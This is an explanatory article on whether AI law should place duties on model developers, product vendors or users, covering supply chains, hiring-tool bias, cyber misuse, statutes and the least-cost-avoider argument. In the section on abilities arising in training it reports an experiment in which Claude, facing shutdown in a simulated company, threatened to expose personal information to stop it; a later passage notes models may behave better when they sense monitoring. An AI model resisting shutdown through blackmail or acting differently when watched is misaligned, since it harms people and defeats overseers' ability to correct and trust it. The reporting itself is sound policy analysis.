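# Regulating AI models versus regulating AI applications and uses

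## Who makes and uses AI systems, and where the law can place duties

AI regulation places legal duties on the firms and people who make, sell or use artificial intelligence, but lawmakers disagree about which of them should carry those duties. Model-level rules apply based on a property of an AI model, such as the amount of computing used to train it, regardless of how the model is later used. Use-level rules apply based on what an AI product is for, such as screening job applicants, regardless of which model it contains. Entity-based rules apply based on a property of a company, such as its revenue or research spending. The European Union's AI Act combines model-level and use-level rules.

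Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, treat the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as central to policy on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Supporters of use-level rules want developers to stay free to experiment, while supporters of model-level rules would rather burden a few developers than the much larger number of users. The choice depends largely on who, between the training of a model and the harm, has the knowledge and means to prevent that harm.

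### Models, systems and the firms around them

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and go into many products, such as the language models behind chatbots. Such a model is of little use without other software around it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 policy and standards documents to distinguish models from systems. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, while an AI system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models.

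The distinction between a model and an application can determine who is taken to court. Sun and colleagues cite the Chinese AlienChat case, in which the makers of a chat application were convicted of producing obscene material. The court found that the components they had added around the model had led it to produce the material, and held them responsible rather than the firm behind the model.

The firm that trains a model is its developer. A downstream firm builds a product on a model that someone else trained. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. EU law uses different terms. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name. The developer of a language model and the vendor of a hiring tool built on it are therefore both providers, of different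 things and with different duties.

One company can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to trace links among AI organisations, starting from 36 large model developers, and mapped a network of about 9,700 organisations. OpenAI appears as a research lab, a supplier of models to other firms and the operator of its own chatbot. Public documents leave out private deals, and coverage is densest around the big developers, so the map is surely missing many of the small firms at the far end of the supply chain.

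### A hiring tool, from training to rejection letter

Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it over the internet. A software vendor builds a résumé-screening tool on the model. An employer buys the tool and uses it to decide which applicants get a phone call.

According to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model products, the developer controls the training data, the parameters, the further training that shapes the model's behaviour, and the decision to release the model. The developer knows how the model did on its own tests, but may not know that a customer is using the model to sort applicants for warehouse jobs, or what those applicants are like.

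The developer's choices still affect job applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked fourteen language models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to pairs of candidates who differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, some showed no significant gap and the others favoured the Black names, by as much as 3.01 points for a small model from Meta.

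Only one model in the test dates from 2023, so the test offers little evidence of a trend over time. The differences among the newer models are better established and matter more here, because a vendor that swaps one model for another may change which applicants get a call without changing anything else in its product. Gao and colleagues used a single prompt and none of the filters a commercial tool would add, so their figures describe the model's contribution to a hiring tool, not the behavior of any product on sale.

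The vendor writes the instructions to the model, chooses the software that extracts facts from résumés, and sets the ranking method and the cut-off score. It sends text to the model and gets text back, often without being able to see the model's internal workings, which *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) treats as typical of such supply chains. It may be able to fine-tune the model (train it further to change its behaviour) if the developer permits that. Testing the parts separately is not enough, because a résumé parser can be unbiased by itself and still contribute to discrimination once a vendor combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score (Sharma and Molamohammadi, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, 2026).

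The employer knows the job, the applicants and, eventually, how well the people it hired performed. It can choose another vendor, change the settings, overrule a rejection or stop using the tool. But it cannot inspect the algorithm, and Sharma and Molamohammadi stress that this fits badly with employment law, which developed on the assumption that the employer controls the whole hiring process. Applicants know the least about how the tool works, and those who are rejected can complain but cannot see the scoring method or the filters.

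*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user such as this employer may be unaware of a risk created further up the supply chain. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several firms' components interact, and appear only when the employer switches the tool on. A law that forces suppliers to share information helps when they are withholding it. It helps much less when nobody yet knows about the risk, because somebody first has to test the assembled system.

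### An intruder uses the same model

Suppose someone opens an account with the same developer and uses the model to find weaknesses in a company's network and write code to exploit them. No vendor or employer stands between the developer and the intruder. If the intruder connects the model to hacking tools, they build the system as well as use it.

The intruder knows the purpose and target of the attack but has every reason to hide both. The victim can patch its own network but may never find out which model the attacker used. That leaves the developer, which can examine the requests that pass through its servers, close the intruder's account and train the next version of the model to refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, disrupted malicious operations, including cyber operations, between December 2025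 and August 2026 and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The report covers only the operations that Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how many the company missed.

A developer can do this only while the model runs on servers it controls or monitors. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so the intruder can work on a private machine. The developer's main chance to prevent the attack is therefore before release.

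The same model poses two different problems for a legislator. Regulators can find the employer, which has a reputation to protect and a reason to comply, and which knows things about the job that the developer does not. A duty to check the tool for bias can sensibly fall on the employer, the vendor, or both. An intruder is unlikely to comply with a duty to file an impact assessment, and criminal law already forbids the attack. The open question is whether to place a further duty on the developer, who might have made the attack harder.

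### What triggers a rule, who bears the duty, and what it demands

Any such rule has a trigger (the fact that brings someone under it), a duty-bearer (the person or firm that must act), and a duty (what they must do). People who argue for "regulating models" or "regulating uses" often mean only one of these, and their opponents answer as if they meant another.

Take an invented rule:

> A company that has trained any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations must screen all staff who handle its trade secrets, and must report twice a year on every AI system it uses internally.

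A model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) triggers the duty, but the duty covers the whole company. It extends to small models trained with far fewer operations than the threshold of 10^26, and to the handling of secrets that are not models. A competitor with equally careless staff has no such duty if none of its models exceeds the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think this design is a sensible intermediate step, though they would prefer the trigger to be a property of the company too. They worry that training compute may stop tracking what a model can do, in which case the rule would cover the wrong companies even if its duties were well drafted. A law could also do the reverse, with a trigger based on the company and duties that apply to each model. For example, it could require every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research,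 a figure Ball and Ramakrishnan use as an illustration, to publish test results for each new model.

Real statutes also mix these elements. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, the figure given in a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. Hiring rules with similar triggers can differ widely in whom they cover. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a New York City law that excludes vendors, while Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, under consideration until March 2025, that would have covered almost everyone in the chain.

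| Rule | Trigger | Duty-bearer | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Use of an automated tool in hiring | The employer | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates |
| Texas HB 1709 (proposed) | Use of AI in decisions that materially affect access to jobs, credit, health care and the like | Developers, distributors and users, except small businesses that use AI | Risk management plan and impact assessment |
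| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Capabilities of a general-purpose model | The developer | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| The invented rule | One model above 10^26 operations | The developer | Staff screening and internal reporting across the company |

### Two meanings of "regulate uses"

"Regulate uses, not models" can mean that the state should enforce existing laws against fraud, discrimination or negligence, whether or not the offender used AI. It can also mean that the state should write new duties for those who use AI in sensitive settings. The two have little in common. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, complained about the confusion in a May 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. He called the enforcement of general law "conduct-level" regulation to distinguish it from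 rules on uses.

Ball's example was a demonstration in which OpenAI's new model guessed a man's mood from his face. The AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses. A manager who reads an employee's face unaided breaks no law. Under conduct-level regulation, neither using the software nor reading the face unaided is an offence until someone does something unlawful with the result. The comparison is open to doubt, since software can watch every employee all day and a manager cannot, but it shows clearly how the two positions differ.

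An American court has already considered how general law applies to a hiring tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through the screening platform of Workday, a software company, and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. Federal employment law covers an employer and "any agent" of the employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims of discriminatory effect to proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because its software took part in deciding whom to reject. She did not decide whether the software discriminated. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) defends her reading against the objection that an agent normally acts under the control of the person who appoints it, whereas employers can neither see nor direct Workday's decision rules. Chang replies that employers keep the right of control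 that matters, since they can reconfigure the tool, override it or cancel the contract.

Enforcing general law can therefore still reach technology companies, including vendors and perhaps developers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats California's suit against OpenAI as a test of whether existing law, applied after the event, can deal with breaches by a company's models and agents. In practice, general law differs from AI-specific rules mainly because it applies after the event. An employer whose screening tool treats everyone fairly owes nothing further under discrimination law, but in New York City it must still commission the audit, publish the summary and notify the candidates.

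### Chronology, 2021 to 2026

- **April 2021.** The European Commission proposed the AI Act. The draft sorted AI systems by risk, and the risk depended chiefly on what a system was for.
- **December 2022.** The member states' governments added provisions on general-purpose AI, for cases in which someone builds it into a high-risk system, as the Council of the EU announced in *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022). The final Act of 2024 gave the developers of general-purpose models duties of their own.
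- **29 September 2024.** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on safeguards for very large models. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected among other things that the bill ignored whether a system is "deployed in high-risk environments".
- **29 September 2025.** Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law built around transparency, and the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) presented it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.
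- **2 August 2026.** The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on the most advanced models, a year after those duties began. It can now demand information and access, order measures against risks, fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The rules on high-risk uses, with which the Act began, now wait until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

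## The case for regulating uses

Opponents of model-level rules want the law to govern uses of AI and leave the development of general-purpose models alone. They range from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist with a cautious, sceptical view of AI, to Andrew Ng, a machine-learning pioneer with a stake in several AI start-ups, as Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* points out. IBM and the chip maker NVIDIA have also suggested regulating AI by use case, according to Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case*, which opposes the idea.

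Some supporters of regulating uses want new rules for sensitive applications, and others would mostly enforce existing laws. Between them they make five claims: that harm depends on context, that developers cannot foresee or control what others do with a general tool, that duties on development fall hardest on small firms and open releases, that existing law punishes most harmful conduct, and that copied models escape model-level rules.

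### Harm depends on context

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the first claim in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment, or the web page behind a link, is malicious, and the attacker doesn't need to show either to the model that writes the email. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, and marketing departments would then lose the tool too. This applies to both open-weight models and hosted ones (run on servers that the developer or another firm controls), since neither kind receives the attachment.

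The phisher doesn't need to jailbreak the model, which means tricking it into producing what its developer trained it to refuse, so the problem would remain even if developers one day fixed jailbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore use a perfectly truthful model to write accurate news summaries, then add the misleading context.

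They write that building a model nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". They would put most defences where attacks reach their targets, such as email scanners and blacklists of dangerous web addresses. They think testers should still attack models before release, but to learn what criminals will soon be able to do, since any model can be misused.

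In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum on AI, Ng compares training compute to the horsepower of an electric motor and considers both poor measures of risk. A 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a blender, but either could go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter he published in 2024, adds that nobody can find out whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

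Ng would scale duties to what an application does and how many people it reaches. A company whose chatbot has 100 million users would have to disclose more than a research project with 100 testers. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a February 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, also proposes tiered duties.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) applies the point about context to the writing of statutes. Older AI tools each did one job, such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants, and most raised the same worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules could cover them all. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, and these uses raise different worries: unsuitable content, leaks of client information and security flaws.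 These uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, so a rule for the model as a whole tends to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

A compute threshold can also miss a misinformation bot built with little compute and cover a harmless climate model. Companies can design around it, as Wang and colleagues illustrate with the EU's law on genetically modified crops. The law covers plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators focus on AI's applications and consequences and use technical triggers only as a last resort. A trigger would be justified only if rules on uses were impractical, the risk was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweighed the harms.

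Narayanan and Kapoor name some exceptions to the claim about context. Child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to produce it. They first listed nonconsensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know who consented. They still think it worthwhile for a developer to block all nudes, because that would block far less legitimate use than refusing to write any email.

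That concession means a refusal can be worthwhile even when the model cannot tell good requests from bad, if it prevents more harm than the legitimate uses it blocks are worth. Refusing email requests would fail that test, but refusing some narrow requests about dangerous pathogens may pass it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a developer who wanted to be certain of stopping bioterrorists would have to block all bioengineering, but a safeguard can be useful without being certain to work. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, similarly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

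The phishing example is also dated, because an AI agent that carries out a whole intrusion, from the first scan to the theft of data, receives much more information about the attack than a model that writes one email. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little to the existing risk from automated searches for software flaws. That judgement does not apply to Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, which the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes as able to find and exploit undiscovered vulnerabilities.

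Others draw the opposite conclusion from the variety of uses. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that nobody can count all the applications of a model like the one behind ChatGPT. He said that a regulator who tries to deal with the more extreme risks one use at a time is playing a losing game of whac-a-mole.

### What developers can foresee and control

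Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the laboratory Answer.AI, compares a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. The maker of such a tool cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), Howard argues that if the law made the maker liable for that harm, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to offer such tools. He would regulate the use of AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. A later essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), recommends legislating for systems rather than models.

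In most cases the law holds people liable only for harm they could have foreseen. According to Wang and colleagues, the developer of a single-purpose tool usually knows what the customer wants it for, and the two often build it together. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know how customers will use it. Even if the developer can guess that someone will use the model in hiring, the model is too complex for the developer to predict the particular outcome. Courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone, and there is a general reluctance to hold makers of other general-purpose tools liable for crimes committed with them.

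Product liability law mostly protects suppliers of parts unless the part is defective or the supplier takes a substantial role in fitting it into the product. Wang and colleagues doubt that this rule suits AI. A motor stays the same when it is installed in a blender, but a firm that fine-tunes a model changes the part itself, and a court then has to work out which firm caused which behaviour.

The argument about foresight came up early in the EU's debate over the AI Act. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, argued that good design could not guarantee a model would be fair or effective in every product built on it. Engler wanted to place the legal duties on the downstream firm, which would then need to test the model thoroughly. Even this version of use-level regulation therefore put a duty on developers, who would have had to hand over the model itself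 for high-risk uses such as hiring.

It is hard to foresee how any model will be used, though this difficulty is easy to overstate. Any developer can foresee that some customers will attempt fraud, and can prepare for it, even without being able to foresee a particular fraud.

Control depends on where the model runs. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it for what. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and think catching misuse afterwards is much easier than training a model to refuse it. An investigator can look at the hundreds of requests an account has made, not just one, and can sometimes match them to an attack that has already happened. Their essay proposes requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also complained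 that developers disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how well monitoring worked.

Developers of hosted models can cut people off. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), the company complied by disabling both models for all its customers, which shut out many people who had done nothing wrong. The maker of a web browser has no comparable power over copies already on people's computers, and neither does the developer of an open-weight model. Howard's comparison therefore fits open-weight models much better than hosted ones.

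Wang and colleagues also think that developers should bear responsibility. Developers keep control of core components, and the few that exist have great power over the firms that depend on their models.

### Who bears the cost

The best-known statement of the third claim comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain if developers had fewer duties. The firm's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argues that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law. If rules on development drive start-ups out, it argues, a few large companies will build all the models and consumers will have less choice.

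The firm's interest justifies checking the argument but doesn't justify dismissing it, and its opponents have interests too. In his Senate statement, Ng accuses large companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to obtain licensing rules that would lock competitors out. In TIME, he says some makers of proprietary models have lobbied for rules that would cripple their free, open-source competitors.

Legislators can exempt small firms by setting a threshold. California's SB 1047, which drew many of these complaints, set one at $100 million in training costs. Accountable AI's *SB 1047* observes that many critics ignored the threshold, and considers discouraging open releases a more serious concern than burdening start-ups. A threshold does not remove that concern. A large company that gives its model away cannot supervise the copies, so any liability for what others do with them gives it a reason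 to stop releasing models. Start-ups and researchers who depend on free models would then lose them, even though the law never applied to them directly. This concern applies only to open-weight models, while compliance costs fall on developers of both open and closed models.

Use-level rules also cost money, and they can apply to many more firms than model-level rules. The economist Sam Hammond has argued that regulating technology by use or risk often produces "a far broader regulatory scope" than regulating the technology itself, citing the EU's AI Act. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, arguing that a regulator of uses must check what everyone does with AI, whereas the laboratory can handle a rule on the technology. Dean Ball quoted both in Hyperdimensional and replied that their objection applies to new rules for each use, not to enforcing general law, which he preferred.

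The number of organisations involved supports Hammond's argument. The supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues contains hundreds of organisations for every large developer, and the employers who buy a hiring tool would add many more. Not all of these would come under a given rule, and a light duty on thousands of firms may cost less in total than a heavy one on five. Ng's proposal to increase duties with the number of users would also protect a start-up with 100 customers. But advocates of use-level rules cannot assume that these burden small businesses less, since the proposed Texas law on AI decisions had to exempt small firms that use AI.

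### How much existing law already covers

Instead of new rules on models, Perault mainly proposes enforcing existing laws on fraud, civil rights, unfair trade practices and antitrust, since "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". The law punishes murder whatever the weapon, and has no special rules for how manufacturers make hammers. Prosecutors might need technical training, and agencies might need to share information, but Perault says neither requires a law on model development. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives HIPAA, the American health privacy law, as a working example. HIPAA has shaped how AI tools handle patients' data, although it predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare.

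Ng gives two more recent examples in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*. The US Federal Trade Commission banned fake product reviews, and a bill called the DEFIANCE Act, which had passed the Senate when Ng wrote, set civil penalties for making and distributing deepfake pornography of people who had not consented. Both target the person who does the harm, whether they used the latest image generator or Microsoft Paint. Neither requires a model to distinguish a customer who wants help with an honest review from a spammer who wants a fake one, which Ng doubts any model could do. These are good examples of rules on conduct, but the fact that they were new suggests that existing law had gaps, at least in how clearly it dealt with these two harms.

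The White House adopted much of this position in its 2026 proposals for federal legislation. With limited exceptions, states could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for other people's unlawful conduct, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They also could not burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. This last condition is close to Ball's conduct-level regulation, and it would rule out many use-level laws as well as model-level ones. Existing agencies would oversee AI in their own sectors. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* quotes the framework's advice to Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI.

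By September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would still override state AI laws.

General law mostly acts after someone has suffered harm and can prove who caused it, which is often hard with AI. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, explains that AI harms tend to be systemic, large in scale and difficult to trace to a cause, and that some are still only risks, whereas a court would look for an injury. A biased hiring tool may turn away thousands of applicants, but each has lost only one chance of an interview, so few will sue.

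A lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Ball, who favoured conduct-level regulation in 2024, argued the next year in work with Ketan Ramakrishnan that regulating uses may fail to address the most distinctive risks of frontier AI, and that a statute should cover the large companies that develop it. The claim about existing law applies equally to hosted and open-weight models, and it is strongest for ordinary, traceable wrongs such as fraud by a company with a known address.

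### Models that anyone can copy

The last claim applies almost entirely to open-weight models. According to Educated Guesswork, safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but a skilled user can switch to an open model that has no safeguards and is already powerful enough for many purposes. Ng noted in 2024 that nobody knew how to stop fine-tuning from removing an open model's trained refusals. Engler made a similar point in the EU debate and concluded that harms from the spread of models called for other measures, such as content moderation by online platforms.

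Open-weight models released abroad make national regulation of models less effective. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it assessed the dangers and concluded that they were not substantially greater than those of existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that within weeks the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. A national law that had delayed gpt-oss would have done little to stop a criminal from downloading a DeepSeek or Alibaba model instead.

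Delay can still be valuable when the most capable model is hosted. After Anthropic announced Mythos, advocates of restricting open-weight models argued that the world's digital infrastructure would not be ready by the time an open-weight equivalent appeared. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* counters that such restrictions could leave defenders less prepared. The Stimson Center warns that focusing on keeping bad actors out concentrates power in a few companies and distracts from strengthening the systems those actors would attack. Both sides want better defences but disagree about whether restricting models gives defenders time to build them or takes away the tools they need.

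In *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as people slowly adopt it, so they expect to have time to respond. But an attacker can adopt a new model much faster than a hospital can replace its old software, so slow change in the economy as a whole does little to protect against cyberattacks.

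Copying also weakens use-level rules. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine can ignore a duty about its use as easily as a duty about its design, until the police find them. Everyone else then has to protect themselves by scanning email, patching networks and doubting photographs. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this places a great burden on the rest of society. They think developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, should bear some of the burden of the bad ones, but that the law has no way to make them.

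## The case for placing duties on developers of the most capable models

Supporters of model-level rules think the law can make developers bear more responsibility, as long as it focuses on the few companies that train frontier models. Their case has five premises. First, training creates some dangerous abilities and tendencies, which turn up in every product built on the model. Second, the developer can find and fix them at the lowest cost. Third, a handful of companies is easier to supervise than millions of users. Fourth, one fix to the model protects everyone downstream and leaves them free to use it as they like. Fifth, the worst harms must be prevented because punishment afterward comes too late.

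*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave the argument its present form. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They wrote "could" because many of the duties would apply before anyone knew what a model was able to do. They left out narrow tools, such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, because their makers intend or can foresee the harm, which makes liability much easier to establish.

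"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed that governments help set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, through licences if necessary. A developer would test each model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether to release it, and monitor it after release.

### Abilities that arise in training

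A model's overall error tends to fall smoothly as its developer adds computing power and data, but particular abilities can improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. A developer may therefore release a model without knowing everything it can do. Rules on how hospitals and banks use AI would not help much against a criminal outside those sectors who discovers a dangerous ability.

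In Canadian testimony published on openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris said that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model", referring to more extreme ones such as those from models that are highly aware of their context. He wanted rules on applications for other risks, and called regulating models and regulating applications "deeply complementary".

The premise applies to a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude was working in a simulated company whose managers planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plans, although nobody had asked it to blackmail anyone.

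However, models can also gain abilities after their developers have trained them. Users got better results from early language models just by asking them to reason step by step, and downstream firms add search engines, other software and fine-tuning. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only when a firm puts the model into a particular agent with particular tools, so risk management has to continue after deployment. Developers can anticipate more of these risks by testing models with tools attached, as the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for, but they cannot test every product in advance.

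### The least-cost avoider

Economists who study accidents look for the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argued that, on efficiency grounds, the law should put the cost of the harm on that party. The party then has a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than paying for it.

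Suppose a model sometimes reveals private details from its training data, and a thousand companies have built it into their products. The numbers in this example are invented. If nobody acts, the flaw will cause $30,000 of harm through each product, or $30 million in all. The developer could remove the flaw from the model for $2 million. Each company could instead block the leaks in its own product equally well for $50,000, or $50 million in all.

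If the law makes the thousand companies pay for the harm, each will pay $30,000 in damages rather than $50,000 for a filter, and the leaks will continue at a total cost of $30 million. If the law makes the developer pay instead, it will spend $2 million to prevent the leaks rather than face the $30 million bill.

In theory the companies could get the same result by paying the developer $2,000 each to fix the model, but they would all have to learn of the flaw and reach an agreement, and each would do better by letting the others pay. Calabresi and Melamed call such obstacles transaction costs. Without transaction costs, the parties would bargain to an efficient result no matter where the law first put the cost of the flaw.

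Gardhouse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They think stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than making every firm that builds an agent add its own overlapping safeguard.

Now suppose that ten of the thousand companies are brokerages that use the model to draft investment advice, and that the harm to prevent is advice that breaks securities law. The brokerages are the least-cost avoiders here, because each already employs compliance officers who could check the drafts for an extra $100,000, or $1 million for all ten. The developer would have to spend $5 million to anticipate every way in which advice can break the law, and it would still not know whether a client was a student or a pensioner.

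Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable for users' securities violations unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. In *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argued that even an individual investor could probably get legal advice on one known plan more cheaply than a developer could guard against every possible violation.

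If more than fifty brokerages had the same problem, the developer's $5 million would be less than the combined cost of their separate checks. Placing the duty on the developer would still be the wrong choice if its safeguard worked much worse than a compliance officer who knows the client.

Deliberate misuse makes it harder to identify the least-cost avoider. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that redesigning a product to protect careless users is often efficient, because one change saves all of them from having to be constantly careful. But it argues that redesigning a product to defeat malicious users is often inefficient, because they can refrain from causing harm without effort, whereas the designer faces an opponent who adapts to each new defence. That would make an intruder who uses a model to attack a company's network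 the least-cost avoider. However, a liability rule has no effect on an intruder whom the police cannot find, so the developer may still be the least-cost avoider among those the law can influence.

When nobody knows who the least-cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can most easily induce the right party to act. This seems to support placing the cost on the developer of a hosted model, which has a contract with each of its customers and can require precautions. But the developer can also use those contracts to push costs onto customers. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how software providers in the United States shifted the management of risk to end-users who had little practical control over it.

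Often more than one party can reduce the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that in such cases a party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. The least-cost argument can therefore justify a duty on developers without justifying an exemption for deployers.

### What the developer can find

The developer's advantage depends on its ability to discover the problem. According to a January 2024 commentary from Brookings, an American think tank, only the companies selling access to models have the records needed for a broad picture of how people use them. But even those records may not reveal the context that the risks of each use depend on.

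Testing before release is also incomplete. Anderljung and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to test a general-purpose model on everything it might do. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a model may also behave better when there are signs that it is being monitored.

Methods for evaluating frontier AI were still immature in 2026. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) called the discipline young and acknowledged that no mature system of independent evaluators existed. OpenAI proposed its own federal law the same month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that OpenAI's proposal described how federal law would override state law in much more detail than it described the measurement methods, thresholds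 and assessors on which everything else depended.

Supporters answer that testing should continue after release. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a lighter risk assessment about every three months and the ability to withdraw a model at short notice. Anthropic proposes a public risk report at least every six months and a published review of it by an independent evaluator. Repeated tests are most useful for hosted models, since a developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model. Anderljung and colleagues also recognised that a superficial test can do harm by creating false confidence.

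### A few companies to supervise

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August 2026. It proposes a federal law that would cover only "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers". The law would apply to companies that had trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

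Each developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it evaluates risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and when it would respond. The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks. Federal examiners would test the models, and a standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect each developer's safety practices. They would check that the developer followed its framework and that the framework was good enough.

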